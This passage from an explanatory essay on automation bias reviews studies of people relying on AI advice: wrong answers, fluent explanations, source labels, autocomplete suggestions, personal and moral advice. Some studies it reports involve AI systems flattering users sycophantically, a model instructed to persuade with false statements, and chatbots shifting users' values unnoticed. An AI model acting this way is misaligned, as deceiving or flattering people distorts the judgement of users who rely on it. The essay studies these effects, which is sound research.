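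Later experiments added a $0.10 reward for a right answer and a $0.10 penalty for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. The table shows the second of these experiments, Study 3, in which participants with money at stake saw a reminder of this at every question. Wrong answers are the remainder after the other two columns.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
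| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less often (for 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more right answers. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. The results were similar in another experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically.

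Marcoccia and colleagues found a drop in "I don't know" answers, but at least some of this reliance may have been reasonable by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard. They argue that the drop can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had not been told how bad the model was. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. A participant used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer, and without stakes, a wrong answer was no worse for them than a blank.

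Other results are harder to defend as reasonable reliance. Participants with AI gave fewer right answers than those without it, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers people knew or could have worked out. Participants with AI also did better when money was at stake, although the advice was the same. This fits the cost-benefit account because it suggests people could use their own judgement more when they had a reason to. The experiment did not record whether those who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere.

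Rewards have had mixed results. The large bonus in the maze study reduced overreliance, and the small stakes here reduced the use of wrong advice, but the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no clear difference. That bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers, so most could expect nothing however carefully they worked. The other two experiments, by contrast, rewarded each right answer. Beck and colleagues also suggest that their workers may already have been doing their best.

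### Misjudged error rates

Someone can correctly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and still check too little if she underestimates the error rate. In Study 2, the only experiment in which Marcoccia and colleagues asked about confidence, participants with access to AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If we read confidence as a probability, they expected to be wrong about 27% of the time. They were actually wrong about 81% of the time and right 17% of the time.

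A check that always exposed a wrong answer would have let users decline it and save ten cents each time. They estimated that such a check was worth just under 3 cents on average, but it was worth about 8. If checking took 5 cents' worth of effort, they would have skipped it because they thought the effort outweighed the benefit.

It is debatable whether this is a bias in how they decided or a false belief about the AI. Better information about error rates would help with a false belief but may not be enough. Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its reliability.

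People also have few opportunities to learn the AI's actual error rate. Participants in the maze studies practised with the AI first and found out after each maze whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, and if they accept answers unchecked, they may never discover which ones were wrong. Checking one draft can help someone judge how closely to check the next, a benefit the formula leaves out. But people may not use this evidence well. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect made no clear difference to later judgements.

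Finding no errors in a small sample of claims is some evidence that a draft isn't terrible, but it isn't enough to conclude that the draft is good. Suppose the analyst checks eight of her 40 claims, which takes 48 minutes without links, and finds no errors. This would happen 66% of the time with a 5% error rate, and 17% of the time with a 20% error rate, which would mean about eight false claims in the report.

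### When other people bear the loss

The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. Beck and colleagues' workers earned a fixed £1.95 for the task. In real work of this kind, an error they missed would go into a dataset and perhaps into AI systems later trained on it. Beck and colleagues add that companies with unclear or misleading emissions reports might benefit. Quick approval can be rational for a worker who will never hear about these consequences. If she accepts too many errors, the problem is then how her employer pays her or how seriously she takes her duty, and training her to recognise automation bias would probably not help much.

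The law can shift part of the loss from an error onto whoever is able to check for it. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site. They also note that courts treat invented citations as a lawyer's failure to verify rather than as an excusable fault in a tool. A lawyer who might otherwise have left the risk to her client therefore has her own reason to spend ten minutes checking citations in a legal database.

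Whether checking is worthwhile can depend on whose loss counts, as the example of the receptionist's leaflet shows. Suppose a call to a nurse takes five minutes, there is a 2% chance that the leaflet contains a dangerous mistake, and the nurse would catch 90% of such mistakes. The call is worthwhile if missing a mistake would cause a loss equivalent to more than about four and a half hours of the receptionist's time. She may face nothing worse than an awkward conversation and a reprint, so if only her own loss counted, she could reasonably skip the call. But a pregnant patient who goes without the vaccine because of the leaflet could end up in hospital with flu. Once the patient's loss counts too, the receptionist should make the call.

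## Fluent reasons and the line between automation bias and persuasion

If the chatbot had explained its advice, the receptionist would have had another reason to skip the call. Suppose the draft had given a false but plausible medical reason for pregnant women to avoid the vaccine. She could have printed the same leaflet either because the chatbot had usually been right before or because the reason convinced her. The first is automation bias, in which advice gains weight from its source, and the second is persuasion, in which a belief changes because of what someone says or writes.

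This distinction didn't arise for Skitka's students, whose aid gave directives without reasons, but language models rarely give only an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the models add supporting details by default, probably because people prefer longer responses and developers train the models on those preferences. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may therefore be responding to its source, its reasons or both, and a count of accepted wrong answers can't show which.

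Learning how often a chatbot errs might help someone who defers to it, but someone who finds its reasons convincing needs a way to check them.

### Varying the label and the text

An experiment could separate the two influences by varying the source label and the text independently. Suppose researchers ask five groups a difficult factual question. One group gets no advice. The other four get the same wrong answer, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human adviser, and presented either alone or with the same three sentences of reasons. The invented figures below are the share of each advised group that gives the wrong answer.

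| Label (invented figures) | Answer alone | Answer with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 45% | 65% |
| Human adviser | 35% | 55% |

In the group without advice, 20% give the wrong answer anyway.

Here, 20% of people would be wrong without help. A bare answer from a human adds 15 points, which is the effect of having any adviser. Labelling the adviser as an AI adds 10 points with or without reasons, and including reasons adds 20 points under either label, which brings the total to 65%. A study that compared only the group given AI-labelled advice with reasons and the group given no advice would find the 45-point increase, but couldn't show how much each of the three factors contributed.

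Real effects may not simply add together. If the human adviser's reasons also produced 65%, the label would matter only when the adviser gave no reasons. If they produced 40%, the AI label would be making the reasons more effective, perhaps because people examined them less closely.

The researchers would need to test right answers too, since reasons are useful if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones and harmful if they make both more convincing. Participants would also have to believe the label, which is difficult if the text reads like a chatbot's.

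### Changing the text

In their experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the text but kept the label the same. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

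| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The 78% therefore includes people who would have made the same mistake without Theta, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

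Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Without links, participants rated explanations for wrong answers as justifying the answer almost as well as explanations for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants still agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time when they opened a link, compared with 76% when they didn't.

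Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. Participants agreed with Theta 70% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. If they had simply deferred to the source, a contradiction in the text should have made no difference. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions that may have differed from the rest in other ways.

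In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not clearly increase reliance. They asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. The group that saw reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the group that saw reasons for the system's uncertainty and 36% for the group that saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. These differences could be due to chance.

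The explanations did affect how people checked. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. Some people therefore read an explanation instead of some of the documents. This is close to the shortcut in the definition of automation bias, but it didn't clearly lead to more errors. It may also have been reasonable, since the explanations drew on the same documents.

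Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to evidence helped people judge the system's output critically. This could explain why their result differs from Kim and colleagues', but the experiment can't confirm that explanation because every participant had the same access. Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, Warren and colleagues' participants could also reject a verdict without giving their own answer.

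### Changing the label

Studies that change only the label on a text have mostly found small effects. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label.

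*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot and by 13.1 points among those who talked to one labeled as AI. The study could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. People may therefore care more about an adviser's motives than about whether it is a machine.

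*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested explicit warnings about an AI system that flattered its users in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. The warnings made the system seem less objective but had a limited effect on how far people took its advice.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that authorship labels had a large effect, but in the opposite direction from automation bias. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it was traditional. Everyone judged comments from the same pool, under one of five descriptions of who had written them. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when participants believed a human had written them, 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments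 received similar ratings under every label.

Participants also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human, with or without AI help, as the author. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that participants relied more on shortcuts. If so, a source label can change how closely people read an argument, but here they read less closely when the label named a human. The task was to judge logic after a short introduction to fallacies, so the result may not extend to someone who wants an answer and isn't looking for flaws.

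Other studies have changed both the label and the style of the text. The participants in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) read financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with a correct label, a false label or none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared the same three styles and found that people rated AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. The label affected ratings of expert-style advice much less. But these are only ratings, and people don't always follow advice they rate highly.

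Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source of either.

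The label studies give little reason to think that people accept a well-argued text because an AI produced it. The source could still matter, since people may defer equally to an AI and a human expert. The two large persuasion trials measured opinions about policies, so they can't show how often people would accept a wrong factual answer.

### A track record in place of a label

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a study similar to the experiment with invented figures, but varied the adviser's track record instead of its label. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. The adviser was either right or wrong on all of the first four, and half of the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth, the adviser always gave a wrong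 answer to a question that the students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%.

Some students discussed each question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw only one line stating an answer. On the fifth question, 42% of those who discussed it switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw one line. The table shows the results for students who had learned the correct answers as they went.

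| Adviser's record | Switched after one line | Switched after a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four right answers | 25% | 67% |
| Four wrong answers | 6% | 21% |

Both the source and the text mattered. A good record raised the rate of switching by 46 percentage points in a conversation and by 19 points with one line. The effects were closer when measured as odds, which a good record multiplied by nearly eight in a conversation and by about five with one line. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that a good record makes arguments especially powerful.

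Students who didn't learn the correct answers were no more likely to follow the adviser with the better record. After a conversation, 48% switched if the adviser had been wrong every time and 38% switched if it had been right every time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most chatbot users are closer to this situation because they seldom learn the correct answers.

Comparing one line with a conversation tests more than the effect of the text. Students who saw one line knew that it came from an AI, whereas the instructions for the conversation mentioned only "an advisor". A conversation also takes longer and lets the adviser answer objections. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade as effectively as possible, using false statements if necessary, so a chatbot that is simply mistaken may be less convincing.

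A fourth experiment paired some participants with GPT-5 and others with a human adviser, without telling them which. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded people 63% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 33% for human advisers. But 94% of the people advised by GPT-5 realised that it was an AI, so the difference could be due to that knowledge, GPT-5's arguments or both.

About half of the people with human advisers thought that their adviser was an AI, and they accepted the adviser's answer about as often as the others did (the two rates were 51% and 47%). Believing that the adviser was an AI therefore seems to have had little effect, although the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. But GPT-5 wrote very differently from the human advisers. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for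 humans.

### Whether being convinced is a bias

If most of the effect comes from the text, it may be wrong to call it a bias. Changing one's mind after reading an argument is ordinary thinking. A student who accepts a false argument because she can't find the flaw has made a mistake, but she has weighed the argument, and a misprint in a textbook would have misled her in the same way. On this view, researchers shouldn't count her answer as automation bias.

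Jones and colleagues' results partly support this objection. On the first four questions in the third experiment, students who didn't learn the correct answers changed their minds 81% of the time when the model argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. When the model gave only one line, the figures were 25% and 32%. The reasons therefore seem to have helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, which wouldn't have happened if they had ignored the content.

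The main reply is that readers can use fluency itself as a shortcut. A reader who can't assess an argument may judge it by how smooth, detailed or expert it sounds. Kim and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why explanations so often increase reliance on wrong answers. Such a reader reads the reasons without weighing them and relies on their style instead of the evidence, much as the pilots relied on an alert instead of their other instruments.

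Several findings fit this reply. The students who benefited from reasons in the third experiment had been confident in their first answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguments for right answers beat arguments for wrong ones by about 17 points among people who were 90% confident in their own view, but by only about one point among people who were 50% confident. The people most likely to ask a chatbot for help are probably closer to the second group. Students who reported enjoying effortful thinking were also harder to persuade.

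Explanations also seem to discourage follow-up questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of participants wanted to ask one after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

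None of this proves that fluency was the cause. An unsure reader could work through an argument carefully and still miss a flaw that only an expert would see. It would help to add a third kind of text to the invented experiment, with reasons as long and polished as the others but circular or irrelevant. Readers would be responding to the style if these reasons raised acceptance as much as real ones did, and to the content if they had no effect.

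Kim and colleagues' use of self-contradicting explanations is a rough version of this test. Participants agreed with them 70% of the time, slightly less than with wrong answers that had no explanation (73%). Fluent prose apparently didn't increase agreement when the flaw was visible in the text. It may still do so when the flaw is a false fact that the reader doesn't know, which is the more common danger with a chatbot.

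Someone who relies on a fluent explanation from an AI fits the definition of automation bias, because the explanation is part of the aid's output and she uses it in place of evidence. But a fluent human could mislead her in the same way, and the label studies suggest that readers would be about as receptive to a human, so reducing her trust in AI might do little good. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated false claims.

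### Opinions shifted by suggested phrases

Writing assistants that complete a user's sentences are a harder case, because they can change an opinion without recommending anything or presenting an argument as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey on the subject.

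Newer experiments with more than 2,500 participants extended this to questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who did not. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of participants with AI support described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

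In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writers had worked out what they thought. Writers then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with each phrase instead of coming up with ideas. They were more likely to include a topic in the finished essay if they had seen suggestions about it, even after the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

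Bengio and colleagues cite a similar result as evidence of automation bias. It somewhat resembles automation bias, because the writer lets the assistant's output replace some of her own thinking. But she regards the opinion as her own, so she isn't deferring to an adviser. People who accepted no suggestions also can't have followed the output in the usual sense.

Persuasion fits some of the suggestions better. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. That reason could change her mind even if she deleted the suggestion. A suggestion that only mentioned wrongful convictions would contain no argument, but it could still shift her view by making her think about innocent people in prison instead of the victims of crime. Bhat and colleagues call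 this "algorithmic agenda-setting", and neither automation bias nor persuasion describes it well.

The experiment with labels and reasons would need changes to test this, because a half-finished sentence doesn't contain an answer that could be shown with and without reasons. Researchers could compare suggestions that only name a topic with suggestions that also give a reason, and tell half of the writers that the phrases came from other people's essays. If naming a topic shifted opinions as much as giving a reason, whichever label the writers were given, agenda-setting would be the best explanation.

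Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on all of these writing studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A writer who does this can see which ideas came from the assistant, but could still give them too much weight.

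## Reliance on AI where no answer is correct

If a suggested phrase changes a writer's view of the death penalty, nobody can show that her new opinion is wrong. Many personal decisions are similar. Suppose a small charity offers a lower-paid job to a bookkeeper who has worked for the same firm for nine years. She describes both jobs to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave. It tells her to take the new job, and she hands in her notice the next morning.

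The usual definition of overreliance doesn't settle whether she relied too much on the chatbot. Its first half requires a wrong output, and "take the new job" isn't right or wrong in the way that a gauge reading or a dose is. The chatbot could get a fact wrong, such as her notice period, or give advice that is bad by almost any standard, such as telling her to resign before she had an offer. But two sensible friends who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether she should take the job. The second half covers delegating a decision that one should have kept, but doesn't specify which decisions those are.

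Measures that need a ground truth fail for the same reason, and waiting for the outcome doesn't provide one. If the charity closes a year into her new job, she still won't know how her old job would have turned out.

### Measuring influence without a right answer

Researchers can test whether advice changes decisions without knowing which decision is right. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people a moral dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path, killing him. Utilitarians would sacrifice one life to save five, while followers of Kant object to using a person merely as a means.

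Before judging, each participant read advice for or against pushing the stranger. ChatGPT had given both kinds of advice in December 2022, in response to questions that differed only in wording. Some participants saw its reasons and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers also told some participants that the advice came from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many judged that pushing was right.

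| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The gap between the two columns is a minimum estimate of the share of people whose judgment depended on the advice. When ChatGPT gave reasons, at least 43% would have answered differently if they had read the opposite advice. That influence is large, and we can measure it without deciding whether pushing is right. But it doesn't show that people relied too much on the advice, since someone torn between two defensible answers may lose little by letting an adviser decide.

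Whether the advice came with reasons made no significant difference here, and neither did its source. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome almost any advice that releases them from a dilemma and justify their choice afterwards. But *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. Perhaps people supply their own reason when advice comes without one, but object when they are given a bad one.

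Participants in the footbridge experiment didn't state a view before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show how many changed their minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged first and then read a language model's argument for the other side. About 37% reversed their judgment on the footbridge case, and 32% did on a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley. The study had no group that read counterarguments written by a person, which might have worked just as well.

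### Four ways to judge the decision

Researchers need a substitute for the right answer if they want to say that the bookkeeper relied too much on the chatbot, and not just that it influenced her. One substitute is whether she reached her goal or fared well. Under Ibrahim and colleagues' outcome-based definition, a person overrelies if she relies on the model and doesn't get the outcome she wanted. This standard is appealing because people usually ask for advice because they want things to go well, and researchers can survey them later to find out whether things did.

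But under this definition, as under other standards that Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, people are blamed for bad luck, such as the charity unexpectedly losing its main donor. The definition also doesn't take into account whether she would have done any better by deciding alone.

A randomised trial can make that comparison for a group, though not for one person. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The rate was about 65% for career advice and above 60% for the highest-stakes advice. The question was a loose measure, since 60% of the hobby group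 also said they had followed advice.

The trial found no lasting difference in well-being between the two groups. For the people who followed the advice, reliance looks appropriate on average if the standard is that their well-being should not decline, but the advice failed if it had to leave them better off than a chat about hobbies. An average can also hide gains for some people and losses for others, and three weeks is a short time in which to judge a change of job.

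Researchers could instead ask the bookkeeper, once she has had time to think, whether she endorses her decision. This allows for bad luck, because she can regret that the charity closed and still believe she was right to go. Researchers also don't have to decide what a good life is for her. But the chatbot may have influenced how she now judges the decision. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. They remained unaware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The study was small, and ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions, but it gives little reason to assume that time to reflect undoes an adviser's influence.

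A more demanding standard is whether the values behind the decision were her own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. They define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Suppose the bookkeeper has always put her family's financial security first, and the chatbot led her, without her noticing, to decide as if meaningful work mattered more. By this standard, that would be a problem even if she was happy with the result, but taking advice that served her values would not.

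But people often discover what they value by talking to others. If a friend had persuaded the bookkeeper to care more about meaningful work, we might say that she had grown. To apply the standard, we have to tell a value she discovered from one the chatbot gave her, and a record of the conversation rarely shows which it is.

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and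 below 1% in those about software development.

The qualitative results are closer to the bookkeeper's case. Some users asked what to do at every step, received complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives, and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The bookkeeper's one question might rate very low on this scale. It would count as mild if she asked for the chatbot's view but made the decision herself, whereas the moderate level describes people who regularly delegate significant decisions.

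Evidence of actual harm was much rarer than potential for it. The study found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and it detected no distorted value judgments. It could detect such judgments only when users recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation, so we can infer little from this about how often they happen.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually made distorted value judgments or acted against their values, partly by definition, because those signs often included regret. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.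 A rating given at the end of a conversation is therefore a poor measure of whether the user would endorse the conversation on reflection, although the high ratings may also mean that some people want to defer.

Researchers can more easily observe whether the bookkeeper considered alternatives before deciding, for example by asking her firm about a different role, talking to her partner or telling the chatbot to argue for staying. This standard is the closest to the definition of automation bias, which concerns seeking and weighing evidence, and it can be applied without knowing how the new job turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures look fine.

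People can ask for alternatives without seriously considering them, however. The bookkeeper could ask for five, glance at the list and resign anyway, and the list would still come from the chatbot. A quick decision can also be a good one. Someone whose manager bullies her doesn't need to spend a week comparing options.

One decision can meet some of the standards and fail others. Suppose a year later the bookkeeper enjoys her work and says she would make the same choice again. She had always put security first, and she never considered asking her old firm for a different role.

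| Standard | Did she rely too much? |
| --- | --- |
| She reached her goal or fared well | No |
| She endorses the decision on reflection | No |
| The values behind it were her own | Possibly, depending on why she stopped putting security first |
| She considered alternatives | Yes |

The alternatives she considered seem the best guide for judging how she used the advice, because her later happiness could be luck. But how people fare matters more for deciding whether chatbots should give career advice at all.

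### When the chatbot repeats the user's own view

Suppose the bookkeeper had almost made up her mind before she asked. In her message, she dwells on how dull her job is and how exciting the charity sounds, and the chatbot tells her that leaving is the right choice. Language models tend to agree with users or flatter them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. She followed the chatbot's advice, but it was repeating her own view, so it may not have displaced any independent judgment. A comparison of her answers before and after the advice would show no reliance, because they are the same. She did nothing wrong by the standard about values either, since the values were hers.

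Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people who answered the same requests for advice. On general questions, the human respondents endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

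In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated its responses 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, the effects on people's judgments were about the same whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a person.

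These experiments had no neutral model because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement. The differences could therefore mean that affirmation made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. This matters for the bookkeeper because, if agreement leaves people where they would have been without advice, a sycophantic chatbot has failed to help her but hasn't misled her.

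She may still have made a mistake by treating the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views. If the chatbot did the same with her, she counted her own opinion twice. That is an error even if both jobs are reasonable choices, because whether the chatbot's agreement was independent of what she wanted to hear is a question of fact. She could test this by starting a new conversation with the same facts but writing as if she leaned towards staying. If the chatbot then recommends staying, its earlier agreement was almost worthless as evidence. Researchers could use the same test to find chatbots that agree with both versions, and then measure how much more confident people become after consulting them.

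Sycophancy also affects which alternatives people consider. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it. A sycophantic chatbot can also draw people away from advisers who would raise such points. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. The difference seemed to come from feeling understood rather than greater certainty. If the bookkeeper still uses her own judgment but stops consulting a sister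 who would have told her to wait, the chatbot has displaced her sister's judgment.

### Whose values the standards express

When there is no right answer, researchers can end up judging outcomes by their own values. A researcher who cares most about financial security may decide that the bookkeeper fared badly, while one who cares most about meaningful work may decide that she fared well. Treating reluctance to apologise as a harm assumes that an apology was due, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably reflect American social norms. The emphasis on authentic values has the same problem, because someone who believes she should follow her parents' wishes may not think that a good decision has to express principles she found for herself.

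One reply is that researchers can describe an influence without judging it. An earlier version of the sycophancy paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), states that its aim is to measure how common affirmation is, and that ideal behaviour for a model will vary between people and cultures. Researchers can count affirming replies without judging them, but calling an intention "prosocial" involves a judgment.

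A better reply is to let users set the standard. Before the bookkeeper opens the chatbot, researchers could ask her to rank pay, security, interesting work and time with her family, and later compare her decision with that ranking. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view in principle. They treat values as personal and argue that an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces her judgment with its own, however good its intentions. They also accept that deference can be harmless, as when children follow their parents' guidance. On this view, a daughter who sincerely values her parents' approval acts on her own values when she follows their advice.

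Refusing to choose a standard wouldn't avoid value judgements either. Developers who train models on users' ratings are already using immediate approval as a standard, and it favours some conversations that people may later regret. The reply is most convincing when the standard is users' goals or their reflective endorsement, because users can supply those criteria themselves. It is less convincing for the requirement to consider alternatives, because a person who would rather hand over a decision may not accept that she should have thought about it more.

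### Whether professional standards can replace ground truth

Professions already have standards, so neither the researcher nor the user has to invent them. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and one student. They recorded how much of each of 12 tasks the teachers would give to AI. Nine teachers accepted drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, and six accepted that level of help with marking quizzes. Farooq and colleagues found that teachers delegated part of a task when a textbook, rubric or similar standard defined a correct output and the teachers could check the AI's work against it.

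In these cases, the standard largely served as a ground truth. One teacher accepted AI marking of multiple-choice questions, but accepted it for other work only if the model had the full rubric. Another had AI write a 12-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. The rest may have been good questions about the subject, but they were wrong for his class, whose exam would follow the textbook. Using them unchecked would therefore have been overreliance by a standard that other teachers there would recognise.

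A rubric leaves more to judgment than an answer key does, since two competent examiners can apply it to the same essay and give different marks. Somebody also has to choose the standard. Most of the teachers let AI draft lesson activities, but none accepted AI-drafted objectives for what the lesson should achieve. And a standard can omit something important. One teacher wouldn't let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the marks didn't show that he had been ill.

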